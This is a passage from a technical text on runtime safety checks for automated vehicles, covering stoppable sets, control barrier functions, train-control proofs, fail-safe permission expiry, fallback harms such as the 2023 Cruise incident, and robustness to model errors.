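- No obstacle appears closer than the smallest gap the check would permit.
- Every delay stays within its bound, every time, including any checks the computer misses.
- The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² from the moment they reach full force until the car stops, and then hold it.
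- A refusal stays in force until a new permission, and the driving controller has no other route to the motor.
- The program rounds every number in the cautious direction.

Some of the proof's assumptions are about the car's surroundings. A car travelling at 20 m/s can stop for a crate that lands 60 m ahead but not for one that lands 45 m ahead, because it covers 12 m before the brakes act and then needs another 33.3 m to stop. Forward invariance assumes continuous motion, whereas a falling crate shortens the gap instantly. A designer can partly address this by treating the limit of what the sensors can detect as if an obstacle stood there, but that doesn't help with objects that drop from a lorry close in front.

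A check that never permits anything also satisfies the induction, so the proof doesn't show that the car can do anything useful. The example rule does leave the car reasonably useful. The formula for the smallest gap gives 0.48 m when v is zero, so the check lets the car creep to within about half a metre of the crate.

### Control barrier functions

The check described so far either gives permission or triggers an emergency stop. A control barrier function instead limits acceleration, tightening the limit gradually as the spare distance shrinks.

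Ames and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the name to optimisation, where engineers add a "barrier" term to a cost function to keep the solution out of unwanted regions. Control theorists later used barrier certificates to prove that systems are safe, apparently rediscovering Nagumo's theorem along the way. Some of the early conditions were stricter than safety requires, and this prompted the modern version. It lets h fall while the car is well inside the safe set, but at a limited rate:

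h′ ≥ −k × h

where k is a decay rate chosen by the designer. (In general, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace k × h.) At the edge, where h = 0, this is Nagumo's condition again.

Putting in the car's h′ and solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ b × (k × h/v − 1)

With b at 6 m/s² and k at 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s has these limits:

| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration |
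|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the driving controller proposes less than the limit, its command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the limit replaces it. When the command includes steering as well as braking, the computer has to find the command closest to the controller's that still meets the condition. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a small computer can solve many times a second.

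The proof that h stays positive uses the product h × e^(kt). This product changes at the rate e^(kt) × (h′ + kh), which is never negative under the rule, so the product never falls. Therefore h at time t is at least its starting value times e^(−kt). If the example car's controller always asks for the most acceleration the rule allows, the spare distance shrinks from 26.7 m to 9.8 m after one second and 3.6 m after two, but never reaches zero.

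The decay rate k sets how early the car slows down. At a steady speed v, the acceleration limit reaches zero when the spare distance is v/k, which for k = 1 per second is one second of driving. At 20 m/s, a car with k = 0.5 must begin to slow 73.3 m from the crate, while one with k = 2 can wait until 43.3 m but must then brake more sharply. An infinitely high k would bring back a rule that does nothing until the spare distance runs out.

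### Delay, intervals and brake limits

The table assumes that commands take effect at once. Suppose instead that each command takes effect 0.60 seconds after the reading it is based on, and that the example car's controller always requests 2 m/s². In a simulation of the formula starting at 60 m, the car leaves the stoppable set after about 1.1 seconds and then hits the crate at about 6 m/s, even though every command obeyed the limit that held when it was calculated.

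A remedy is to apply the limit to the state the car will be in when the command acts. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the next 0.60 seconds, it will be 47.6 m from the crate at 21.2 m/s, and the limit for that state is −3.1 m/s². The filter must therefore order moderate braking at 60 m. If it remembers the commands it has already sent and they all told the car to hold its speed, the predicted state is 48 m at 20 m/s and the limit is −1.6 m/s². This works as long as the prediction is exact, or errs towards a shorter gap and a higher speed. (Robust versions of barrier functions also allow for errors in the model.)

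Checking at intervals causes a different problem, because the acceleration stays fixed between checks while the limit keeps tightening. This does no harm in the example, where k is 1 per second and the check runs every 0.10 seconds, because h loses only about a tenth of its value between checks and stays positive. With k at 20 per second, however, the check lets a car with 34 m of room and a speed of 20 m/s brake at only 2 m/s², and 0.10 seconds later the car is 66 cm short of the room it needs to stop.

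*Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) handles the intervals between updates by computing a command that is safe for every state in a small box around the last measured one. The computer calculates a new command when the state leaves the box or when a set time runs out. It chooses the longest time from a fixed list for which the brakes can still meet the safety condition. In simulations of a car following another, the method needed fewer updates than a version with a fixed time and changed the acceleration more smoothly. But the theorem assumes that a suitable command exists at every update, and the model has no delay between a command and its effect, so the example car's 0.60-second delay would have to be accounted for separately.

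A barrier function can fail when braking is limited. The gap d doesn't work as h on its own, because it changes at the rate −v whatever the brakes are doing at that instant, so the condition puts no limit on the acceleration. One known fix is to add a multiple of the gap's rate of change, which gives h = d − cv. With c at 1 second, a car at 20 m/s may come as close as 20 m. At that distance, the condition requires braking at 20 m/s², but the car can brake at only 6 m/s². The computer finds no permissible command, because the brakes can't keep the car in the set where h ≥ 0.

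The 2021 paper on input-constrained barrier functions deals with this by repeatedly trimming the set until the available inputs can keep the system inside what remains. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, build the function from a prediction. For each state, they find the input sequence that maximizes the original function's smallest future value, and use that maximum as the new function's value. The predicted path must also reach, within the horizon, a state from which the system can stay safe forever. For the car, with standstill as the safe end state, the method returns d − v²/(2b), as the reachability game did. The horizon has to cover the whole stop, which takes 3.3 seconds from 20 m/s.

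The end-state requirement rules out escapes that are clear after 3 seconds but not guaranteed to stay safe afterward. A vehicle that can't stop can also meet it. Wiltz and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with a minimum speed, whose safe end state is a place far enough from the obstacle to drive in circles.

*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) applies a similar idea to two small drones with unpredictable disturbances. The method starts from a backup controller and a small set of states known to be invariant under it. At every moment, the computer calculates a box that contains every state the drones could reach under the backup controller. An optimisation then adjusts the main controller's command so that this box will still fit inside the small set at some time within the horizon. The drones can therefore fly well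 outside the small set as long as the backup controller could bring them back, and it may never have to act. If the optimisation finds no solution, the motors receive the backup command.

The pair of drones has a state of eight numbers, more than a grid-based reachability calculation can usually handle. The box comes from a single simulation of a system with twice as many numbers, which takes under 5 milliseconds. The optimisation takes under 1 millisecond, so an on-board computer could update the command 100 times a second. In flight, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the small set contains the states in which the car is stopped short of the crate. The stoppable set contains every state from which full braking brings the car into that small set.

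### Train control

Railways have used the same reasoning for longer. In the most advanced level of the European Train Control System, a trackside control centre radios each train its limit, called a movement authority. In their 2009 paper *European Train Control System*, Platzer and Quesel proved that this scheme prevents collisions under conditions they worked out. They used a theorem prover called KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof and so catches errors in the algebra.

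If every train stays inside its own authority and the authorities never overlap, no two trains can collide. We can therefore analyze one train and one end point, however many trains are in the network. This reduction doesn't carry over to cars on a road, because nobody allots them stretches of lane.

An authority also sets a speed z that the train must not exceed beyond its end point, which is zero if the train has to stop there. A train at speed v, with a distance d to the end point and braking power b, can obey its authority if and only if

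v² − z² ≤ 2b × d

With z at zero, this is the stoppable set. Platzer and Quesel then asked how far from the end point the train must start braking if it can accelerate at up to A and its control decisions take up to ε seconds to act. They proved that the distance must be at least

(v² − z²)/(2b) + (A/b + 1) × (A × ε²/2 + ε × v)

This is a rearrangement of the earlier formula, so with the car's numbers it also gives 49.8 m. The proof shows that the condition is both sufficient and necessary, so a train that starts braking any later can overrun its authority in some allowed case.

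The safety proof has the same structure as the induction over checks. The controller runs in a loop, and the prover shows that the train can obey its authority before the first pass and that every pass preserves this ability. The speed controller may choose any acceleration from −b to A while the train is below the recommended speed, so the proof treats it as an untrusted driving controller. The automatic train protection acts as the permission check and overrides the speed controller once the train reaches the braking point. From then on, full braking keeps the train safe. Before that point, the formula ensures that the train can still obey its authority after one more cycle at full acceleration.

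The control centre must also obey a rule, because it could make a safe train unsafe by moving the end point closer. When z is zero before and after the change, the centre may only move the end point forward. The centre can send an emergency message, which makes the train brake at full force, but the theorem guarantees only that the train stops within its existing authority. It does not guarantee that the train stops before a tree that falls across the track inside that stretch, just as a vehicle may be unable to stop before a crate that lands too close.

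Platzer and Quesel found that a controller built directly from the informal specification was unsafe because the specification did not state these conditions. They also proved that a train obeying the conditions can reach any point on the line, as long as the trains ahead move on. Further theorems cover a common type of speed controller, in place of a free choice of acceleration, and bounded errors in the acceleration, such as those from wind and friction.

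The basic model assumes that trains never reverse without clearance, that full braking power is available as soon as the decision takes effect, and that the centre receives correct information about where each train ends. A single number, ε, stands for all the delays. This is reasonable for a first proof, but air brakes on a long freight train build up force gradually as the pressure change travels along it. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a list of verified work on train control, includes a 2017 proof by Mitsch, Gario and colleagues that models this spread of pressure on flat track.

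### The safe distance in Isabelle

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a safe distance but doesn't define it. Rizaldi and Immler (2026), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, see a legal risk in this for makers of automated cars, who may be liable for a crash without knowing what distance would have been enough. They interpret the rule to mean that two cars must not collide if both brake as hard as they can, and they formalised this in Isabelle, another program that checks proofs.

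Their model treats each car as a point, the front bumper of one and the rear bumper of the other. Both cars brake at constant rates until they stop, and neither reverses. Three cases cover everything that can happen:

- If the rear car would stop short of the place where the front car began to brake, no collision occurs.
- If the rear car's stopping point is level with the front car's or beyond it, they collide.
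- If it lies in between, they collide only if their paths meet while both are still moving.

Comparing stopping points misses the third case, as it did for the automated car behind the lorry with weaker brakes. The Isabelle proof settles this case by testing whether the gap, a quadratic function of time, reaches zero before either vehicle stops.

Rizaldi and Immler derive checkers from the theorems, which are programs that decide whether two cars keep a safe distance. They also extend the definition of a safe distance to include a reaction time. A manufacturer could run such a checker inside the car to test its planned paths. The theorems concern one emergency stop by two cars in a lane, so they establish that a distance is enough at one moment. The designer still needs an induction like the one above, or Platzer and Quesel's loop, to show that a car that keeps checking can always still stop.

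### Invariant sets for learned controllers

All of these proofs assume that the untrusted controller may behave as badly as possible. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) instead looks for an invariant set for one particular learned controller, with no check to restrain it. It is meant for a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer and may not change it.

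The researchers treat the controller and the machine together as one function that turns the current state into the state one control period later. If every state in a set leads back into the set after one step, the state will also be in the set after every later step. They test whether a box of states leads back into itself using α,β-CROWN, an existing tool that can prove that a neural network's outputs stay within given bounds for every input in a box.

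But an invariant set is rarely box-shaped. Song and colleagues train a second neural network, which can run both forwards and backwards, to distort the space of states until the set becomes a box. They test the box there and map it back to the original space. If the box fails the test, the method reports failure, so flawed training can't produce a false proof, though it can waste time.

The method found an invariant set for all 45 controllers the researchers tried: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a pole balanced on a cart and 5 for a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically. A competing method found none, but the researchers didn't let it adjust the controller during its search, as it normally does, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears.

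The problems were small. The state had two numbers for the pendulum, four for the cart and six for the aircraft, and the controllers had 128 neurons for the first two and 24 for the aircraft. The proven sets for the aircraft had only 0.016% to 0.025% of the volume that experts had asked for. They span a wide range in most of the six dimensions but fill only about 0.3% of the box that encloses them, so an aircraft with each number in its normal range would almost always be outside the proven set.

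The proof is also limited to a model that moves in steps. To cover the time between steps, the designer has to calculate how far the real machine can stray in one control period, enlarge the set by that much, and show that it still avoids every unsafe state. The model doesn't include disturbances either, so a gust of wind could carry the aircraft out of a set this thin.

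## Designing the switch to emergency braking

The proof that the car always remains able to stop assumes that full braking takes effect whenever permission runs out. The software and brake hardware must ensure this in every cycle, even when a sensor freezes, a message is lost or the computer running the check crashes.

### The decision in order

Ten times a second, the check on the example car works through four steps.

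1. Read the state: the gap, the speed, the times at which the sensors measured them, and the command that the driving controller proposes.
2. Test whether the readings are usable. If one is missing, implausible or more than 0.20 seconds old, refuse.
3. Calculate time-to-harm and compare it with the reaction budget of 0.60 seconds.
4. If time-to-harm is longer, permit the command. If it isn't, look for a milder command that passes and limit the controller to that. If there is none, brake.

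The age limit follows from the reaction budget, which allows up to 0.10 seconds for perception and up to 0.10 seconds for a result to wait for the next check. The age test has to come before the comparison because an old reading can make the vehicle appear safer than it is. A gap of 60 m at 20 m/s yields a time-to-harm of 0.95 seconds, however long ago the sensor measured it.

Checking time stamps doesn't catch every stale reading, because a frozen sensor can keep sending the same gap with a new time stamp. Hobbs and colleagues suggest watching for missing "heartbeats", the signals components send regularly to show they are running, and testing whether incoming values are reasonable. At 20 m/s, the gap to a stationary crate should shrink by about 2 m between scans, so two identical readings in a row point to a fault.

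The option to limit acceleration in step 4 works only if the motor reliably obeys the cap. With a cap of zero in force, the car can't speed up during the reaction time, so the smallest gap at 20 m/s falls from 49.8 m to 45.3 m. A car approaching the crate crosses those 4.5 m in under a quarter of a second, so the cap hardly helps there. The cap is much more useful in traffic. Behind a car that also drives at 20 m/s and may brake at 8 m/s², the smallest gap falls from 24.8 m to 20.3 m. The capped car can therefore follow at 22 m indefinitely, while the check would make an uncapped car brake at that distance.

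*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that edits the commands of a faulty cruise controller. In its example, a car must stay more than 10 m behind another that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and the controller issues one command a second. The enforcer delays one acceleration by 0.29 seconds because the gap is still too short, and later suppresses another entirely. It also inserts a command to slow down between two of the controller's commands, when it calculates that the gap is about to cross a limit. The car in front never brakes, so the example illustrates the editing but is little guide to emergencies.

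### Why permission has to expire

A crashed computer can't send a refusal, so the brake unit has to treat a missing message as a refusal. Every permission therefore needs an expiry time, and the brakes come on if no new permission arrives before then.

The example car's expiry time follows from the induction over checks. A permission based on a reading taken at time t covers the car until t + 0.60 seconds. The brakes need 0.25 seconds to build up force, so they must start by t + 0.35 seconds unless a permission based on a newer reading has arrived. With this rule, a missed check does not increase the reaction budget.

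The timer has to count from the sensor reading, because a permission can reach the brake unit up to 0.25 seconds later. If a 0.35-second timer started on arrival, the brakes could come on 0.25 seconds too late, and a vehicle moving at 20 m/s would travel 5 m in that time. The sensor computer and the brake unit therefore need synchronized clocks.

The drawback is that one lost message causes an emergency stop. A designer can tolerate one lost message by raising the budget to 0.70 seconds, but the check then refuses permission about 2.8 m earlier. Alternatively, the length of the permission can depend on time-to-harm. At 60 m from the crate, time-to-harm is 0.95 seconds, so the permission could stay valid for 0.70 seconds after the reading. At 150 m, time-to-harm is 3.7 seconds, and the permission could last for more than 3 seconds. But the permission covers only obstacles that were there at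 the time of the reading, and a crate can land on the road before the next one, so the designer has to cap how long a permission lasts.

### Events between the check and the action

The preprint *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, April 2026) studies the gap between decision and action in software agents. In one example, an agent asks to transfer money, and a policy engine checks the balance and allows the transfer. Before the transfer runs, another transaction reduces the balance, and the money goes out even though the rule now forbids it. Fernandez calls a system "split" if deciding and acting are separate steps, and "atomic" if they form a single step that no other event can interrupt.

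One proof shows that a split system, which decides and acts in separate steps, can't match an atomic one, which does both in a single step, in every possible sequence of events. The proof assumes that outside events can change whether the action is allowed, that they can happen at any moment between decision and action, and that the system can't predict, prevent or delay them. A cleverer policy doesn't help, because the state it evaluates may have changed by the time the action runs.

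A moving car is always a split system, because its position changes between the check and the action. A database can lock a record while it decides, but a car keeps moving during the 0.25 seconds its brakes take to build up force. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and the check permits a command when the crate is 50 m away. If the command then waits in a queue for one second, the car will be 30 m from the crate and will need 33.3 m to stop.

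A safe check is still possible under the theorem. Fernandez's definitions require a decision that never refuses an action outright if the rule allows it in the current state, and the permission check deliberately breaks that requirement. At 45 m and 20 m/s the car can still stop, but the check refuses because it tests every state the car could reach before the brakes act. It can do this because physics limits how far the gap and speed can change in 0.60 seconds, whereas a bank balance can drop to zero at once. The drawbacks are that the check refuses some actions that would have been safe and that the guarantee depends on the disturbance limits the designer chose.

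The brake or motor unit can make one part of the process atomic by comparing a command with the permission in the same step that executes it. Otherwise a permission to hold the speed might release an acceleration that was waiting behind it in the queue. Fernandez shows that escalating a decision to a human still leaves a gap between check and action, because the human's approval takes effect in a later state than the one that prompted the question. If a remote operator approves a manoeuvre after five seconds, the check has to run again before the car carries it out.

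### The Simplex architecture

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture as the form of run time assurance in which control switches fully from the untrusted controller to a trusted backup controller when a simple monitor detects an approaching violation. In the example car, the backup controller only brakes, at 6 m/s² or more.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two approaches that differ in how far they trust the backup controller. The first verifies the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, so the main controller needs no certificate. The second assumes nothing about the backup controller. In every cycle, the computer simulates the backup controller's response and stores it if it is safe. If the next simulation fails, the vehicle follows the most recent stored response. The first approach suits braking in a straight line, which is simple enough to verify in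 advance. The second suits a backup controller that steers, because an escape path depends on where other road users are, but accurate simulation gets harder the further ahead it has to look.

A vehicle that must avoid several dangers may need several monitors, whose fallbacks can conflict. Engineers met this problem in fighter aircraft, where one system avoids the ground and another avoids other aircraft. They combined them into one system that accounts for both dangers before it chooses a manoeuvre. A car has the same problem if one monitor requires hard braking for a crate and another detects a lorry close behind.

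### Keeping the check outside the model

Manufacturers could instead train a driving model to be safe, without a separate check. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue against relying on training alone for robots that run on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They accept that training improves typical behaviour. But if a trained model fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops its output from reaching the motors. Catastrophic failures are also rare in real-world data, so the model learns least about them.

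The proposed alternative is a set of guardrails that engineers can verify and update independently of the model, and that no command can bypass. A decision gate screens the plan and can send it back for replanning. An action gate enforces physical limits on the commands. The design needs both because a filter that calculates distances can't detect that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous in a particular context, while a system that can assess context is too slow to prevent a collision.

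The permission check described so far is only an action gate. It would let a car drive slowly over a fire hose, because gap and speed don't distinguish the hose from other objects. This position paper argues from the published literature and reports no experiment comparing separate guardrails with built-in safety. Its case for separate guardrails is strongest for braking, where a short calculation can be verified completely, and weaker for the decision gate, which may have to rely on a learned model.

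### One failed test has to be enough

Some designs combine many signals into a single safety score. For example, a car might have five risk signals: a faulty sensor, a poor view of the lane markings, a mismatch with the map, jerky driving, and too little time-to-harm. Each adds 0.2 to a total when it fires, and the car brakes when the total reaches 0.3. If only the time-to-harm signal fires, the total is 0.2, so the car does not brake and hits the crate.

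*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, September 2026), a paper on high-risk AI agents, proposes "runtime assurance contracts". A contract lists mandatory tests, each of which can pass, fail or return "unknown". The agent may act only if every test passes, whatever its other scores. A reviewer's approval lapses if the input, the rules or the output changes after the review. If an action needs human review and no reviewer is available in time, the agent has to wait or stop.

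He compared this rule with a weighted score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. With example weights and an example threshold, the score let through 56 of the 63 cases that should have been blocked. After he tuned the threshold with hindsight, the score matched the contract in every case. He also proves that, if signals are either on or off and each fires alone in some case, the threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight for the two to agree. In the car example, that means a threshold of 0.2, at which any single signal triggers braking. So a score can be safe, but only if each signal is enough to trigger braking on its own, which makes adding them up unnecessary.

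An AI model that had not seen the tests wrote 124 further cases. On these, the contract and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faults. No test checked for those faults, so no way of combining the tests could have caught them. The arithmetic of the veto also applies to cars, but the percentages don't, because the cases are synthetic and come from software.

### Braking at the last moment or easing off early

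A control barrier function limits the acceleration earlier and more gradually than a check that only permits or brakes, so the two affect the passengers and the traffic behind differently.

Suppose a car approaches the crate at 20 m/s with a human driver following 20 m behind, who needs 1.5 seconds to react and can also brake at 6 m/s². If the check makes the car brake at 6 m/s² from the start, the driver hits it at a closing speed of 9 m/s, a little over 30 km/h. If the car instead uses a barrier function with a decay rate of 1 per second, it starts to slow 53.3 m from the crate, ignoring delays. Its braking reaches 3 m/s² after about three-quarters of a second and peaks at about 5.4 m/s². If the driver behind starts reacting when the brake lights come on, with the same reaction time and braking, about 10 m remains between the cars.

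The barrier function starts braking more gently, but also earlier. With the 0.60-second delay included, it already orders braking at 60 m, about 10 m before the simple check would refuse the driving controller's command. In dense traffic it would override the controller far more often. It also requires a model of how the car's state responds to each command, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this takes more computing power. If the computer finds no permissible command, the car needs a fallback. A sensible design uses both methods, with the barrier function acting first and the simple check as a backup for when an obstacle appears suddenly or the barrier function's filter fails.

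### When to release the brake

Ending emergency braking as soon as the check permits driving again can cause a fault called chattering. Suppose the check denies permission at a gap of 49 m and a speed of 20 m/s. Full braking shrinks the required gap faster than the actual gap, so the car regains permission after 0.2 seconds. If the controller is still set to drive at 20 m/s, the car accelerates, loses permission again, and lurches between full braking and acceleration several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and unpleasant rides among the consequences.

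One remedy is hysteresis, where the condition for releasing the brake is stricter than the condition for applying it. If the check refuses permission at 0.60 seconds but releases the brake only when time-to-harm exceeds 1.0 second, the same car brakes for about 1.5 seconds and slows to just under 11 m/s before the controller takes over again. The proof allows release as soon as a new permission is due, so this margin is for comfort and brake life.

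Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition holds. That condition can be a fixed time, a particular state such as standstill, or a decision by a human. An unlatched system hands back control as soon as the danger has passed. For an ordinary refusal in traffic, hysteresis is probably enough. After a collision or a sensor fault, there is good reason to keep the car latched until a human has checked it, because the readings that would justify releasing it may be faulty.

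### How late the F-16 intervenes

Fighter pilots had to be persuaded to accept the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls, but their experience with it shows that late intervention can work. The system intervenes when the aircraft's predicted recovery path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground on a digital terrain map. It pulls up at five times the force of gravity and ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

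According to Hobbs and colleagues, the engineers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and only their third was to prevent collisions. The system must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. During development, one pilot indicated that a single false "fly-up", a pull-up with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Avoiding interference therefore also helped prevent collisions, because the system can't prevent them when it is off.

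Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither dates its count, so today's total may be higher. Both organisations helped develop the system. The US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

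A good controller's braking plays the same role for a car as the comfort threshold does for pilots, so the check should refuse only after such a controller would already have acted. A controller that slows from 20 m/s at a comfortable 3 m/s² starts braking about 67 m from its intended stopping point, well before the 49.8 m limit. But if it aims to stop exactly at the crate, the check interrupts it at about 10 m/s, because the check still allows for a sudden acceleration during the reaction time. If the controller aims to stop 2.5 m short, the check never intervenes, so a designer can avoid such needless emergency stops without weakening the check.

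Two features of the aircraft system would be wrong for the car. The first is that the aircraft system must not activate if a subsystem it relies on fails. An aircraft with a failed sensor normally still has a competent pilot, and an automatic pull-up based on bad data could itself cause a crash. The car has only an untrusted controller, but the car can stop on the road, which an F-16 can't do in the air, so its check must refuse permission when a subsystem fails. The second feature is the pilot's switch for turning the system off. The driving controller must not have one, because it is untrusted.

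### When the fallback does harm

Braking to a stop is a good fallback only if the stopped car is safe, and on a motorway it may not be. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. Behind a bend or the crest of a hill, that driver may not see the stationary car in time. The stop still satisfies the induction, since its set of safe states describes only the gap in front. A designer can add the traffic behind to the state, or have the car creep to the hard shoulder after stopping, but that movement needs its own permission and can also cause harm.

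Steering is the main alternative to braking. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers* simulates a lorry that pulls out and blocks a T-junction in front of an automated car travelling at 30 to 72 km/h. Across 1,165 combinations of speed and warning time on a dry road, steering around the lorry avoided the collision in 81% of cases, while braking alone avoided it in 45%. The average impact speed was about 9 km/h with steering and 18.9 km/h with braking. When the warning time was 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy avoided more than 27% of collisions. With one second of warning on a road as slippery as ice, none worked at any speed.

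These results concern a car that has already lost its guarantee, because the lorry appears closer than the smallest gap the check would permit. Steering is useful in such cases, but it is a poor replacement for braking while the car can still stop, because the car can brake without knowing whether the next lane is clear. The simulations vary the speeds, the warning time, the road grip and the width of the gap beside the lorry, but they include no oncoming or following traffic and assume that the car detects everything around it. A real swerve could therefore end in a different collision that the 81% doesn't count. The paper lists swerving when there is no danger, swerving too late into oncoming traffic, and continuing into an unsafe lane among the hazards.

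The most serious known case of a harmful fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 m. When Cruise recalled its fleet the following month, it explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic.

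Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because it takes a stopped car out of a live lane. A check based only on the gap and the speed would have permitted it too, because the car was stationary with a clear road ahead, and the formula then requires a gap of only 0.48 m before the car may move. The state did not include the person under the car. After any impact, the check must therefore also test whether the space under and around the car is clear. If the sensors can't establish that, the answer is "unknown", which counts as a refusal, and the car stays where it is until a human has looked. The stopped car may delay the traffic behind it, or even an ambulance, but people at the scene can still limit those harms.

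## Dealing with a wrong model of the vehicle or the road

The proof that the car can always still stop relies on a braking rate, a reaction time and a measured gap. If one of these is wrong, the check cannot detect the error, because it uses the same wrong value.

### One wrong number at a time

Let b be the braking the check assumes and b′ the braking the car actually achieves. When the car brakes as hard as it can at the edge of the stoppable set, its spare distance h changes at the rate

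h′ = −v(1 − b′/b)

If b′ equals b, h stays constant and the proof holds. If b′ is smaller, h drops below zero at once and keeps falling until the car stops or hits something.

At 20 m/s, the smallest gap the check permits between the example car and the crate is 49.8 m. From there, the car can only just stop before the crate if the controller accelerates until the brakes act. Now suppose one number changes and the others stay the same.

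| What is wrong | Assumed | Real | Impact speed if the controller accelerates | Impact speed if it holds 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 15.0 m/s | 13.2 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.60 s | 1.0 s | 11.8 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
| Gap | 49.8 m | 44.8 m | 7.7 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

In the first row, the brakes act when the car is 37.5 m from the crate and moving at 21.2 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s² over that distance reduces the square of the speed from 449 to 224 m²/s², so the car hits the crate at 15.0 m/s (54 km/h). A well-behaved controller reduces the impact speed in all three crashes but prevents none of them. With all three errors together and an accelerating controller, the car hits the crate at 18.5 m/s.

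Small errors can cause surprisingly fast impacts. A car that is e metres short of the room it needs to stop hits the crate at √(2be), so a gap error of one metre leads to an impact at 3.5 m/s. If the brakes are 10% weaker than assumed, the impact is at 6.7 m/s.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors are wrong values in an otherwise correct model, such as those for grip, load or brake wear. If a full load makes the car 25% heavier and the brakes can't exert more force, the car's deceleration falls from 6 to 4.8 m/s², and it hits the crate at 9.5 m/s.

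Other errors come from forces and delays that the model leaves out. The two-number model of the car leaves out slope. On a 5% downhill gradient, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² to any acceleration and subtracts the same amount from braking, which is enough to cause an impact at 7.1 m/s. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes an automated truck following another vehicle. The controller's simple model left out air drag, rolling resistance, the powertrain and the delays in sensing, computing and communication. In a detailed simulation with an engine, clutch, gearbox, tyres and brakes, the truck avoided a crash but left the set that its controller was supposed to keep it in.

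Perception can also fail. The calculation leaves out any obstacle that the sensors never report, so the car reaches it at full speed even if the other values are conservative.

Finally, other road users may exceed the designer's bounds, whether those bounds are harsh or mild. Suppose the example car follows another at 20 m/s with the smallest permitted gap of 24.8 m, which assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 5 m less, and the example car hits it at 7.7 m/s. Overestimating the gap by 5 m has the same effect.

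The car can in principle detect model errors caused by weak brakes or slopes, because these change its own motion. A missed obstacle does not change that motion, and the car can measure another driver's hard braking only once it has begun.

### Fixed margins

The simplest remedy is to assume a worse value than expected. If the car's own braking may be as weak as 3 m/s², the check uses b = 3, and the smallest permitted gap to a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s grows from 49.8 m to 87.3 m. Behind a car that may brake at 8 m/s², the gap grows from 24.8 m to 62.3 m. That is more than three seconds of driving, which is too long a gap to hold in dense traffic.

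A safety margin should be added to the quantity that is uncertain. An extra 5 m of distance covers a 5 m error in the gap at any speed, but it covers less error in braking strength as the car speeds up, because the stopping distance grows. At 10 m/s it makes up for brakes that are 32% weaker than assumed, at 20 m/s for brakes that are 12% weaker, and at 30 m/s for brakes that are only 6% weaker.

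A fixed margin needs no new theory and is easy to inspect. It works as long as the real value is never worse than the one the designer assumed, but it makes the car more cautious than necessary on every good road.

### Barrier functions that allow for error

A control barrier function uses the model to choose commands that keep h from falling too fast. A robust barrier function must do this for every model error in a given set. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) considers errors where the input the machine receives lies between two fixed multiples of the command. In that paper, a set is robust if a single controller can keep the machine inside it for every error within those limits.

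This approach works well for weak brakes. Suppose the brakes deliver between half and all of the braking the computer orders. To be safe, the filter must order twice what the ordinary formula gives. At the edge of the original stoppable set, the formula gives 6 m/s², so the filter would order 12 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver. The designer therefore has to shrink the set first by using b = 3 m/s² in h. At 20 m/s, this moves the edge from 33.3 m to 66.7 m, where the filter orders 6 m/s². This requires as much extra distance as a fixed margin does, but one rule covers every brake strength within the limits, even if the strength changes during the stop.

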